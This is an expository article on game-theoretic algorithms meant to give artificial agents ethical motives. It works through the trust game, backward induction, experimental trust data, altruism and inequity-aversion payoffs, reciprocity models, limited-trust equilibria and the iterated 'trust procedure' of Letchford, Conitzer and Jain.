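# Algorithms that compute ethical solutions to games

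## Sequential games and why the standard solution leaves out trust

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Computer scientists write algorithms that take a description of a game and return a way to play it. Most of these algorithms rest on the assumption that each player pursues only its own payoff. In sequential games, where players move one after another, that assumption often rules out trust and leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. Several researchers have therefore proposed algorithms with a built-in ethical motive for artificial agents that deal with people or with each other.

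Special rules might be enough for a single application, but an agent that acts in many settings needs a way of reasoning that works across them. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI research has gained a great deal from techniques that work in every domain, but that moral decision making has no such general theory. Their examples of moral decisions come from a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash and a kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors are a poor match swap donors with one another. Algorithms already choose these swaps. Game theory at least offers a common language for describing such different settings.

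### Games as trees

A player is a person, a firm, a piece of software or anything else that makes a choice in the game. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A game tree, also called the extensive form, shows the possible moves as branches. It starts from a single point, splits wherever a player has to choose, and ends in leaves, each listing every player's payoff. A game has perfect information if every player sees all earlier moves before choosing. Chess has perfect information, but poker doesn't because some cards are hidden.

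The trust game fits on a very small tree. Player 1 receives some money and may hand over part of it, the experimenter triples whatever she hands over, and player 2 may return some of the tripled sum. Conitzer and colleagues draw a version in which player 1 has $100 and gives $0, $50 or $100, while player 2 returns a multiple of $100. It has seven leaves:

| Player 1 gives | Player 2 receives | Player 2 returns | Outcome (player 1, player 2) |
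|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | nothing to return | (100, 0) |
| $50 | $150 | $0 | (50, 150) |
| $50 | $150 | $100 | (150, 50) |
| $100 | $300 | $0 | (0, 300) |
| $100 | $300 | $100 | (100, 200) |
| $100 | $300 | $200 | (200, 100) |
| $100 | $300 | $300 | (300, 0) |

A strategy is a plan that specifies one choice for every point where the player might have to move, including points that play never reaches. Player 1 has three strategies here. Player 2 has eight, because his plan needs one of two possible responses to a gift of $50 and one of four possible responses to a gift of $100.

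An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In the small trust game, only the last four rows of the table qualify. Both players prefer (100, 200) to (50, 150) and (200, 100) to (150, 50), and four outcomes improve on (100, 0) for at least one player without making the other worse off. Pareto optimality is a weak test, though, since even (0, 300), where player 2 keeps everything, passes it.

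### Solving from the end

A solution concept is a rule for deciding which ways of playing a game count as its solutions. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) defines as one where each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so that nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. For games on a tree, theorists usually require a stricter kind of solution, which they find by working from the last moves to the first.

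Suppose player 1 has given $50. Player 2 now holds $150 and can keep it all or send back $100. If he wants only money, he keeps it all, and player 1 ends up with $50. If she has given $100, player 2 holds $300 and can keep $300, $200, $100 or nothing. He again returns nothing, so she ends up with $0. Player 1 can work this out before she moves. She gives nothing because that leaves her with $100, and the game ends at (100, 0).

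This method, called backward induction, yields a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by deviating alone at any point of the game. Requiring this at every point rules out some Nash equilibria. For example, suppose player 2 plans to return $100 if he receives $300, and nothing if he receives $150. Player 1 then gets $100 whether she gives everything or nothing, so giving nothing is still a best response, and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame perfect, because player 2 would do better to keep all $300 if he received it. Both kinds of equilibrium lead to the same payoffs here, since every Nash equilibrium of this game ends at (100, 0).

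Nor do the coarse amounts cause the trouble. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015), in *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, set out the general argument in symbols. Let both players start with $10, let player 1 send *x*, and let player 2 return *y*, which can be anything from 0 to 3*x*. (Their own version adds a fixed fee for player 1, which changes nothing.) The payoffs are then

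player 1: 10 − *x* + *y*

player 2: 10 + 3*x* − *y*

Every dollar player 2 returns lowers his payoff, so his best choice is to return nothing, whatever *x* is. Player 1 is then left with 10 − *x*, which is largest when she sends nothing. Each player ends up with $10, though they would have had $40 to share if she had sent everything.

Cooperation can fail this way even if Player 1 is not selfish, because it is enough for her to suspect that Player 2 is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which Claudia and Laura have exchanged promises and Claudia is due to perform first. Claudia would keep her word, but she suspects that Laura, having already benefited, would see no reason to keep hers. Thomas Hobbes gave this reasoning to his "Foole" in *Leviathan* (1651). So Claudia does not perform, then neither does Laura, and both do worse than if they had kept their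 promises.

### Why one pass is enough

Backward induction takes little computation. The algorithm visits each decision point once, after all the points below it, and compares the options there. In the small trust game this takes six comparisons: one where player 2 holds $150, three where he holds $300, and two at the top. A tree with *n* nodes (decision points and leaves together) has *n* − 1 branches, and the algorithm looks at each branch once, so the work grows in proportion to *n*. Checking whole strategies one by one would take far more work, since a player with twenty yes-or-no decisions has more than a million strategies.

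The algorithm needs only one pass because nothing higher in the tree can change a decision lower down. What player 2 does with $300 depends only on the payoffs at the four leaves below him, which are fixed before the calculation starts. The algorithm can settle his choice once, regardless of what player 1 gave up to put him there or what she hoped for. This makes the computation fast, but it also leaves out trust. A procedure in which player 2's aims depend on what player 1 risked may have to return to decisions it has already made, which raises the question of how much extra computation it needs.

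Computer scientists answer that question with two terms. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on a tree with *n* nodes, it takes at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of *n* steps. An algorithm that takes *n*² steps qualifies, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps does not. For a tree of a thousand nodes, *n*² is a million, and 2ⁿ is a number with 302 digits. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class called NP. For some problems in NP, nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all inputs. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for the whole class, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, so a particular tree may still be easy. Polynomial time in *n* also assumes that the whole tree is written out, which is infeasible for chess.

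### What people do

People mostly do not play the standard solution. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed the original experiment to remove the ordinary reasons for behaving well. The partners were anonymous and played only once, which ruled out reputation, contracts and punishment, and a double-blind procedure kept the experimenters from learning who made which decision. The experiment had 32 pairs of students, and each student started with $10.

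Thirty of the 32 first movers sent something. *Gender and Culture* (Croson and Buchan, 1999) reports that on average they sent $5.16 and got back $4.66. The amounts varied widely, according to EconPort's handbook summary of the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Five first movers sent all $10, and others sent as little as $1. Of the 28 second movers whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned $1 or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent.

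The standard solution predicted the behavior of first movers very badly. For second movers the result is mixed, since many of them did roughly what the theory predicts. The averages also imply that a typical pair left with about $30 between them, against the $20 they would have had without any trust. But player 1 finished with $9.50, so player 2 took the whole gain and a little of player 1's money.

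Berg and colleagues then ran a second treatment with 28 new pairs, who first read a report of what the earlier players had done, including their betrayals. First movers still sent slightly more than before, $5.36 on average, and got back $6.46. This is an average gain of $1.10, compared with an average loss of 50 cents in the first treatment. The difference in paybacks is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, so it is weak evidence.

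*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications of the trust game, with more than 23,000 participants. First movers sent on average 50 percent of what they had, according to the pooled figures quoted in *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024), and in the 137 games with data on the second move, second movers returned 37 percent of the money available to them. Where the experimenter triples the money, that comes to about $1.11 for each dollar sent, so trusting roughly breaks even. But *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that in many individual studies first movers lost money on average. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier working paper by Johnson and Mislin, lists studies in which first movers sent as little as 31 percent and as much as 76 percent. Part of this variation comes from details of the set-up, such as whether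 the money is paid at random and whether the partner is simulated.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people depart from the standard solution because many think it wrong for player 2 to keep everything after player 1 has trusted him. They doubt that people are unable to do the calculation, since the trust game is so simple. Some evidence supports their view. Jiang and colleagues mention a study by Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000) in which some first movers filled in a questionnaire designed to make them think strategically, and the amounts they invested did not fall. Croson and Buchan, who ran the game with 186 students in China, Japan, Korea and the United States, asked second movers how obliged they felt to return at least what they had been sent. Of the women, 57 percent felt "extremely obligated", compared with 24 percent of the men. In all, 85 percent of second movers returned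 at least that much, though some participants had been able to communicate, which probably increased the amounts returned.

First movers seem to have mixed motives. Kovacs and colleagues had 7,236 people from representative samples of six rich countries play the game, and asked them how much they expected to get back. Given those expectations, self-interest alone could explain only about 44 percent of the decisions to send. The best single predictor of how much people sent was how much they gave away in a separate task where the recipient could give nothing back. But even combined with everything else the researchers measured, it left 82 percent of the variation in amounts sent unexplained.

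### Where ethics can enter the computation

A designer who wants an agent to reach an outcome other than (100, 0) can change the payoffs, the rule for solving the game, or the game itself.

Changing the payoffs means keeping backward induction but replacing the numbers at the leaves with ones that represent everything a player cares about, not only money. If player 2 would be ashamed to keep all $300, his payoff at that leaf should be less than 300. If it is below 200, backward induction has him return something. Game theory allows this, because a payoff can include the welfare of others. The assumption that payoffs are simply sums of money comes from the usual analysis of the trust game.

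Conitzer and colleagues think this is incomplete, and their example is betrayal. Player 1 knowingly puts player 2 in a position to benefit them both, and player 2 uses it to take more for himself at player 1's expense. The researchers think this is wrong partly because of what player 1 did beforehand, so one cannot first write down how much each player cares about the other and then solve the game.

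This argument needs a qualification. Each leaf of a tree lies at the end of exactly one path, so a designer could include the whole history of the game, even gratitude, in the payoff at that leaf. The difficulty is that how much player 1 risked depends on what she would have got by playing safe. In the small trust game that is easy to determine, because playing safe leads straight to a leaf worth $100. In a larger game, playing safe leads to further moves by both players, so we have to solve the game to know what it is worth to her. But we can't solve the game without the payoffs, which depend on that worth.

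There is experimental evidence that people's concern for each other works something like this. *Epistemic Conditions and Social Preferences in Trust Games* (Gillies and Rigdon, 2008) used a game in which player 1 either stops, leaving both players with $10, or passes the move to player 2, who chooses between ($15, $25) and ($0, $40). The experiment varied who knew the payoffs. What player 1 knew should not matter to player 2 if he cares only about how the money ends up, but it should matter a good deal if he is repaying trust, because player 1 cannot have trusted him with a risk she didn't know about. The choices fitted the explanation based on trust and not the one based only on final payoffs. This is one laboratory experiment on one very simple game, but it does test the difference between these two motives.

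Changing the rule for solving means starting from the money at the leaves but replacing backward induction with another way to derive a recommendation from the tree. The trust procedure of Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008) takes this approach, solving a game repeatedly and adjusting what the players want after each round.

Changing the game means altering the players' options or the consequences of their choices, while leaving the players selfish. If player 2 could bind himself in advance to return $200 out of $300, player 1 would give everything, and plain backward induction would end at (200, 100). An ordinary promise would not achieve this, because player 2 would gain by breaking it. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argued that moral norms bind people in real life, because people are committed to keeping their promises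 and penalising those who do not. Changing the game is not always clearly distinct from changing the payoffs. A fine for keeping the money lowers player 2's payoff at that leaf, just as shame does, but someone has to collect the fine, while the shame comes from player 2 himself.

These procedures do not settle which outcome is ethical. They are called "ethical" because of what motivated their design. A designer who objects to betrayal might accept any outcome that gives player 1 her $100 back, while one who cares about need would first ask which player is poor, which the game tree does not show. Conitzer and colleagues expect such disagreement. For example, some people think it is wrong to lie to protect a family member, and others think it is a duty. The researchers do not require a moral AI system to give one true answer in such cases. Its builders could adopt the values of a particular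 person or group, or combine many people's values by something like a vote, but each of these choices is itself open to moral objection.

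## Adding concern for others to the players' motives

The simplest way to give an agent an ethical motive is to keep backward induction and change the payoffs so that they also reflect what the other player gets. The choice of formula for the new payoffs matters a good deal in the small trust game.

### Altruism

The plainest formula, linear altruism, adds a fixed share of the other player's money to one's own:

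utility = own money + *a* × the other's money

A player with *a* = 0 is selfish, and a player with *a* = 1 values the other player's payoff as much as her own. Murray, Garg and Nagi (2021), in *Limited-trust equilibria*, trace the idea to Ledyard (1994), whose players weigh their own payoff against everyone's total. With two players, his version reduces to the formula above, with *a* between 0 and 1.

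Suppose player 1 gives $100 and player 2 returns *r* dollars. His utility is then

(300 − *r*) + *a* × *r* = 300 − (1 − *a*) × *r*

Every dollar he returns lowers this number if *a* is below 1, so he returns nothing, and raises it if *a* is above 1, so he returns everything. If *a* is exactly 1, he is indifferent. The same holds after a gift of $50. No value of *a* makes him strictly prefer to return $100 or $200 out of $300, though many people would call either a decent response. Within Ledyard's range, he never strictly prefers to return anything.

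Player 1 can be altruistic too, with odd results. If both players have the same *a*, below 1, player 1 expects nothing back. Giving nothing is then worth 100 to her, giving $50 is worth 50 + 150*a*, and giving $100 is worth 300*a*. All three are equal at *a* = 1/3. Above that she gives everything, and the game ends at (0, 300). This triples the money but involves no trust, because she knows she will get nothing back. With *a* between 1 and 3, player 2 returns everything and the game ends at (300, 0). Above 3, player 1 gives only $50, because player 2 can then return at most $100 of his $150 and must keep the other $50.

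Murray and colleagues have two other objections to linear altruism. First, a player who would give up €1 so that someone else gets €2 must also give up €100 so that someone else gets €200. Second, a player who cares very little about each other person may still give away all she can when many people benefit. This happens with more than 10,000 other people if each dollar she gives up brings each of them one cent and she values their money at a hundredth of her own. Altruism also doesn't always help the group. Murray and colleagues cite a result by Chen and colleagues (2014) on games in which *n* players share costs. With selfish players, the worst equilibrium can be *n* times as bad as the best arrangement, and with altruists it can be *n*/(1 − *a*) times as bad.

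### Aversion to inequality

A player might care about the gap between the two payoffs, and not about the other's payoff as such. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed a formula for this, which for two players is

utility = own money − *e* × (how far the other is ahead) − *g* × (how far one is ahead oneself)

Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. The envy weight *e* (Fehr and Schmidt's α) measures how much a player minds being behind, and the guilt weight *g* (their β) measures how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so *g* is no larger than *e*. They also assume that *g* lies between 0 and 1. A player with *g* = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to someone poorer. With *g* = 1 she would be willing to throw a dollar away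 to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible.

After a gift of $100, player 2 has these options:

| Player 2 returns | Outcome | His utility | With *g* = 0.6, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | (0, 300) | 300 − 300*g* | 120 |
| $100 | (100, 200) | 200 − 100*g* | 140 |
| $200 | (200, 100) | 100 − 100*e* | 0 |
| $300 | (300, 0) | −300*e* | −300 |

Returning $100 beats returning nothing when 200 − 100*g* is larger than 300 − 300*g*, or when *g* is above 0.5. Returning $200 is never better than returning $100, since it costs player 2 another $100 and takes him from $100 ahead to $100 behind. So player 2 returns $100 if his guilt weight is between 0.5 and 1. After a gift of $50, he keeps the whole $150, because his only alternative also takes him from $100 ahead to $100 behind.

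This looks like progress, but player 1 still has to decide whether to give. Her utilities are

give $0, ending at (100, 0): 100 − 100*g*

give $50, ending at (50, 150): 50 − 100*e*

give $100, ending at (100, 200): 100 − 100*e*

She ends up with $100 whether she gives everything or nothing, so the only difference is whether she is $100 ahead or behind. Since *e* is at least as large as *g*, she never strictly prefers to be behind. She is indifferent if the two weights are equal, as they are for a selfish player 1, whose weights are both zero.

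This result comes from the $100 steps. If player 2 could return any amount, a guilt weight above 0.5 would lead him to return enough to leave each player with $150, and player 1 would have a good reason to give everything. The steps made no difference in the standard solution, but here they determine whether player 1 gains by trusting player 2.

Fehr and Schmidt designed their model to explain experimental results, and it relies heavily on envy to do so. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of a fixed sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Most offers are between 40 and 50 percent, and responders often reject low ones. An altruist would accept them, but an inequity-averse player with *e* = 1 rejects anything below a third. A designer may not want an artificial agent to be envious. With *e* = 4, one of Fehr and Schmidt's examples, an agent would pay a dollar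 to make a richer partner $1.25 poorer. Fehr and Schmidt also show that in some public-good games, where people pay into a common fund, a single selfish player can bring everyone else's contribution down to zero, even if the others care a lot about equality.

### A debt and a windfall

Both formulas use only the amounts of money at a leaf. If player 1 had no money and no move to make, and the experimenter handed player 2 $300 and let him pass some of it on, player 2 would have the same four outcomes to choose from as after a gift of $100. Each formula would give the same four numbers, so he would make the same choice. No values of *a*, *e* and *g* can distinguish this windfall from the trust game, where he owes the money to someone who took a risk on him.

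People do seem to respond to being trusted. Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, cite an experiment by McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003) in which second movers were more likely to give up money in a trust game than in a matching game without the first move. A designer could still adjust the payoffs by hand to include what a player owes for being trusted, but someone would then have to work out who has trusted whom in every new game, which the algorithm was supposed to do.

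The prisoner's dilemma raises a similar problem, although its two players choose at the same time. In the version in Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 so that the other gets 4 more, while a player who cooperates with a defector gives up only 1 so that the other gets 5 more. An altruist with a fixed concern for others who makes the first sacrifice must therefore also make the second. But people often cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so Rabin concludes that their concern for another person depends on how that person behaves.

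### Repaying kindness

Rabin's model lets payoffs depend on what the players believe as well as on what they do. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989) had worked out the mathematics of such "psychological games". Rabin's players help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind, but they do less of both the more it reduces their own material payoffs.

To measure player 1's kindness, Rabin holds fixed what she expects player 2 to do. She then chooses among a known set of outcomes, as if she alone were dividing the money. Of these he considers only the Pareto-optimal ones and takes the highest and the lowest amount that player 2 could get. The midpoint is player 2's "equitable payoff", and

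kindness = (what she gives him − his equitable payoff) ÷ (the most she could give him − the least she could give him)

The least in the last bracket covers all her options, including wasteful ones. Kindness lies between −1 and ½, and Rabin sets it to zero if she has no influence on what player 2 gets. Each player then maximizes

own money + (the other's kindness to me) × (1 + my kindness to the other)

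Rabin calls the result a fairness equilibrium if everyone's beliefs are also correct, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who faces a cooperator can give him 4 or 0. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, so the equitable payoff is 2, and cooperating has a kindness of (4 − 2) ÷ 4 = ½. If all the payoffs are multiplied by a number *X* that represents the size of the stakes, each player has a utility of 4*X* + ½ × 1½ when both cooperate, and would get 6*X* + ½ × ½ by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when *X* is below ¼, but not when the stakes are higher. Intentions also matter. If player 2 can only cooperate, player 1 defects, because player 2's forced cooperation gives her no kindness to return.

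This model has drawbacks for a designer. Rabin doesn't say what the units are, so a designer can't translate a threshold of ¼ into dollars. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at any stakes. Using a slightly smoothed kindness formula, Rabin proves that every game has an equilibrium in which neither player is kind, so the model never guarantees goodwill. The algorithm also can no longer determine player 2's choice before analyzing moves higher up the tree, because what he wants to do with $300 now depends on what he thinks player 1 expected when she gave it to him. Fehr and Schmidt agree that intentions matter, but they left them out of their own model because psychological games are so much harder to apply.

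### The paradox of trust

This model of reciprocity does not explain repaid trust in the small trust game without the $50 option. Suppose player 1 gives $100 because she expects $200 back. Given that expectation, she is choosing between (100, 0) and (200, 100). Only (200, 100) is Pareto-optimal, so player 2's equitable payoff is the $100 he gets there, and her kindness is zero. A selfish person with the same expectation would have done the same. Player 2 has no kindness to repay, so he keeps the $300. Her expectation was therefore wrong, and trust followed by repayment is not an equilibrium. Isoni and Sugden call this the paradox of trust.

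The result is stranger when the $50 option is restored. Suppose player 2 plans to return $200 out of $300 but nothing out of $150. Player 1's options then lead to (100, 0), (50, 150) and (200, 100), and player 2's equitable payoff is $125, halfway between 100 and 150. If player 1 gives everything, player 2 ends up with $100. Her kindness is therefore (100 − 125) ÷ 150, or −1/6, which means the largest act of trust in the game counts as slightly unkind.

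Rabin gave an example in which he found cooperation plausible, although his model implies that people don't cooperate. Two partners can split their profits evenly for 5 each, or one can leave her money in the project and rely on the other to share later. The other can then share, for 6 each, or take all 12. Rabin suggested that people may have a separate wish to reward trust, but he did not build it into the model.

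Isoni and Sugden think the model describes kindness correctly, but that trust is different from kindness. They imagine a worker whose employer pays her more than he has to, hoping she will work harder. She might reason that he is trying to raise profits rather than being kind, and that she is free to look after her own interests too. Her reasoning is not psychologically odd. The same difficulty arises in the later models of Charness and Rabin (2002) and of Falk and Fischbacher (2006), which define kindness differently.

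To address this problem, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) extended Rabin's model to games with several moves and changed the benchmark for kindness so that it no longer depends only on what player 1 expects. An option drops out of the comparison only if another option is at least as good for both players whatever player 2 does next, and sometimes better. Giving nothing now stays in the comparison, because if player 1 gives, player 2 could keep all $300 and leave her with nothing. Player 2's equitable payoff becomes $50, the average of $0 and $100. Player 1 leaves him with $100, so her gift is kind and he has a kindness to repay. If he cares enough about repaying kindness, trust and repayment can form an equilibrium, and in the windfall version he still keeps the money.

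Isoni and Sugden object that the new benchmark depends on options that nobody would use. They compare two games in which player 1 either stops at (0, 0) or passes the move to player 2, who can choose (1, 1). Player 2's alternative is (0.5, −0.5) in the first game and (0.5, 0.5) in the second. Player 2 prefers (1, 1) in both, so passing the move is sensible. Yet the revised definition counts passing as kind in the first game and neutral in the second, only because of an alternative that player 2 has no reason to take. Player 2 behaves the same way in both games, which may matter more to a designer than psychological plausibility. But an agent that kept track of kindness would make the same mistake in larger games, where it could give up some of its own payoff to repay kindness that the other player never showed.

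Isoni and Sugden propose reciprocal cooperation, in which people do their part in a mutually beneficial arrangement provided the others do theirs. The proposal builds on Sugden's 1984 model of contributions to public goods. In that model, each person works out what equal contribution from everyone in the group would suit her best, and owes that much or the smallest contribution anyone else makes, whichever is less. Expecting to benefit spoils kindness but not this motive, which aims at mutual benefit. Isoni and Sugden show that the idea works in a two-person game, but they only sketch it, and Sugden is defending his own earlier model.

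### Limited trust

Murray and colleagues take a more practical approach. They ask why people give up a seat on the bus to an injured stranger they will never meet again, and answer that small favors pay off if most people do them. Their players meet in many different games over time, perhaps never in the same one twice. Each player *i* has a cap δ*ᵢ*, the most she is willing to sacrifice in a single game. In a limited-trust equilibrium, every player's strategy satisfies two conditions, given what the others do:

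(the most she could get) − (what she gets) ≤ δ*ᵢ*

the total payoff of all players is as large as any strategy within her cap can make it

Suppose player 2 has settled on a move, and player 1 can choose between payoffs of (5, 5) and (6, 2), with her own payoff listed first. A selfish player 1 chooses (6, 2). With a cap of 0.5 on how much she gives up on average, she can't choose (5, 5) outright, because that would lower her payoff by 1, so she tosses a coin between the two. On average she gives up 0.5, player 2 gains 1.5, and the total rises from 8 to 9.

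Because the cap is a fixed amount, a player may give up €1 so that someone else gains €2, yet refuse to give up €100 so that someone else gains €200. The cap also allows moderate generosity, whereas linear altruism tends to make players give either everything or nothing. Suppose four people can pay into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally among them. Each dollar a person contributes returns 50 cents to her and so costs her 50 cents. With a cap of $10, she contributes $20 if she has that much.

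Murray and colleagues prove that every finite game has a limited-trust equilibrium if all the caps are above zero. Finding one when players move simultaneously is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known algorithm that finds it quickly on all inputs. Finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is already this hard. The standard shortcuts are also difficult to apply to the limited-trust version, because each player's strategy contains an optimization problem of its own. The computation is much easier when one player moves after seeing the other's choice.

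Players who try to help each other can also end up lowering the total payoff. In one small example, the total is 6.2 in the Nash equilibrium but only about 6.09 in the limited-trust equilibrium with caps of 0.1. Murray and colleagues compare this to two drivers at a narrow junction who keep waving each other through.

Such cases were rare in their simulations. They generated 100 random games with two moves per player from each of three payoff distributions, and another 100 with three moves, leaving out games in which a Nash equilibrium already gave the highest total. Both players had the same cap, which varied from 0.01 to 1. With payoffs from a geometric distribution, the total rose by about twice the cap, so each player gained on average about as much as she was willing to lose. The paper's abstract reports this result. With uniformly distributed payoffs, the total rose by only 1.3 times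 the cap, or about two-thirds of a cap per player. The method also favored good results, since the program first looked for limited-trust equilibria at least as good as the best Nash equilibrium and dropped this requirement only after 50 failed attempts. Two players with equal caps are also the easy case, because a generous player who keeps meeting selfish ones loses her cap each time and gets nothing in return.

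A more basic problem appears in the small trust game, where a rule for raising the total gives player 2 no reason to repay, because he cannot change the total. The players have $300 between them after a gift of $100, and $200 after a gift of $50, whatever he returns. With a cap of $100, he satisfies the rule whether he returns $100 or nothing. Only player 1 can affect the total. If she expects nothing back, she gives away as much as her cap allows, so a cap of $50 leads to (50, 150) and a cap of $100 leads to (0, 300).

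Player 2 can even end up worse off if player 1 knows that he is generous. Murray and colleagues give an example in which player 1 moves first. When both have a cap of 1, the game ends at (6, 4). When both have a cap of 1.5, she can count on him to accept a larger loss, so she steers the game to (8, 1.5). His payoff falls from 4 to 1.5, and the total falls from 10 to 9.5.

One variant, which Murray and colleagues call cooperative complete knowledge, does better. The players first work out the ordinary solution, which in the small trust game is (100, 0), and measure their losses from there. They then pick the outcome with the highest total that leaves neither of them further below that solution than their cap allows. (The inequality is reversed in the main text but correct in the appendix.) Any cap below $100 for player 1 rules out (0, 300), because that outcome leaves her $100 worse off than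 if she had never trusted player 2. The trust procedure also compares what player 1 gets with an earlier solution of the game. But the variant gives no way to choose between (100, 200), (200, 100) and (300, 0), which all have the same total. It also depends on player 2 following the plan, even though once he is holding the $300, the smallest of these repayments costs him $100, whatever his cap is.

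## Solving the game repeatedly so that trust is not betrayed

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, told an interviewer that pure altruism is very easy to handle in game theory, but that he found little in the literature on the feeling of owing someone something because of what they did earlier (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*). This is a little unfair to Rabin and his successors, who had tried to model that feeling using beliefs about beliefs.

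Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008) had already proposed a simpler answer, the trust procedure, in *An "Ethical" Game-Theoretic Solution Concept for Two-Player Perfect-Information Games*. The procedure solves the game, adjusts the players' preferences based on the solution, and solves it again. The first solution gives the amount player 1 would get without trusting anyone. In the next round, player 2 tries to leave her with at least that much.

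### The rule

Conitzer and colleagues describe the adjustment in words. After each solution, player 2 comes to want player 1 to receive at least what she got in that solution, unless this would leave him with less than he got in it. The reconstruction below follows that description and fills the gaps in the simplest way. It may differ in detail from the formal definition of 2008, and the proofs and running times below apply only to the reconstruction.

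Suppose the last solution gave player 1 the amount *t*₁ and player 2 the amount *t*₂. These two numbers are the target. A leaf is acceptable if

player 1's payoff ≥ *t*₁ and player 2's payoff ≥ *t*₂

Each player then ranks the leaves by three rules, in this order:

1. An acceptable leaf beats an unacceptable one.
2. Between two leaves of the same kind, the one with more money for oneself wins.
3. If one's own money is the same at both, the one with more money for the other player wins.

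The first rule contains the duty, which binds both players. The third rule is an addition, because the description doesn't mention ties, and it matters a good deal.

The algorithm computes the first target by backward induction, using only the monetary payoffs. It then runs backward induction again with the new ranking. If the resulting payoffs match the target, it stops. Otherwise, they become the new target and the algorithm repeats the process.

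Within a round, the ranking depends only on the leaf and the target, so a single pass through the tree is enough. Between rounds, the algorithm accounts for what player 1 risked, using the previous round's solution to calculate how much playing safe is worth to her.

In slides for a talk, Conitzer (2017) illustrates the concept with a parking game. Player 1 can wait or move aside, and if she moves aside, player 2 can steal the spot or pass. The outcomes are (3, 0), (4, 1) and (0, 3), apparently for waiting, passing and stealing, respectively. A selfish player 2 would steal the spot, so player 1 waits, and the first solution is (3, 0). In the second round, player 2 has to leave her with at least 3 if he can do so without falling below 0. Passing meets both conditions, so he passes and she moves aside. No other leaf can match the new target of (4, 1), so the loop ends.

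### The small trust game, round by round

The small trust game takes longer, because player 1 has two ways to trust. Each row of this table is one run of backward induction:

| Target | Player 2's choice after $50 | Player 2's choice after $100 | Player 1 gives | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (50, 150) | (0, 300) | $0 | (100, 0) |
| (100, 0) | (150, 50) | (100, 200) | $50 | (150, 50) |
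| (150, 50) | (150, 50) | (200, 100) | $100 | (200, 100) |
| (200, 100) | (50, 150) | (200, 100) | $100 | (200, 100) |

In the second row, player 2 must leave player 1 with at least $100. If she gives $100, he returns $100 and keeps $200. If she gives $50, he would like to return $50, but he can only return multiples of $100, so he returns $100 and she ends up with $150. She therefore prefers to give $50.

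That raises the target to (150, 50). If player 1 gives everything, a $100 return from player 2 now leaves her $50 short, so player 2 returns $200 instead. Player 1 therefore gives everything, and the game ends at (200, 100). As the last row shows, no other leaf gives player 1 at least $200 and player 2 at least $100.

Conitzer and colleagues say that in the trust game player 2 comes to value player 1 getting back at least what she gave him. This matches the second row exactly, but in the third row he has to return more than she gave. If the loop stopped after one adjustment, the players would end at (150, 50), although both prefer (200, 100).

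The procedure also distinguishes a debt from a windfall. Suppose the experimenter hands player 2 the $300 and player 1 has no move. This is a dictator game, which Isoni and Sugden define as any game in which one player chooses how to divide payoffs between himself and another. The first solution is (0, 300). No other leaf gives player 2 as much, so he keeps everything. He has the same four options as after a gift of $100 but behaves differently, and no setting of the altruism or inequality weights could produce that difference.

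The paradox of trust does not arise either, because the trust procedure does not depend on whether player 1 was kind or what her reasons were. It only compares what she gets with what she would have had.

The solution is still not an equilibrium for selfish players, because Player 2 would do better to keep the $300. The procedure computes how two people would play if both accepted the duty, and an agent that gives $100 to a partner who does not accept the duty loses the $100.

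### When the duty lapses

Player 2 does not have to make himself worse off than he was in the last solution. Suppose player 1 can stop at (2, 0) or continue, and if she continues, player 2 chooses between (0, 5) and (3, −1). A selfish player 2 would take the 5, so player 1 stops and the target is (2, 0). In the next round, he could give her the 2 she is due only by choosing (3, −1), which would leave him worse off than if she had stopped. Neither of his leaves is acceptable, so the duty lapses and he would take the 5. Player 1 expects this and stops, so the solution remains (2, 0).

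If (3, −1) is changed to (3, 1), player 2 can leave player 1 with more than 2 and still come out ahead, so he must. Player 1 therefore continues, and the game ends at (3, 1). Player 2 gets 4 less than if he had taken the 5, but the only comparison that counts is with what he would get if nobody trusted him, and he gets 1 more than that.

This seems at least partly right. Player 1 cannot place player 2 under an obligation just by putting him in a position where he has to give something up to help her. If she could, people could impose obligations on each other by taking pointless risks.

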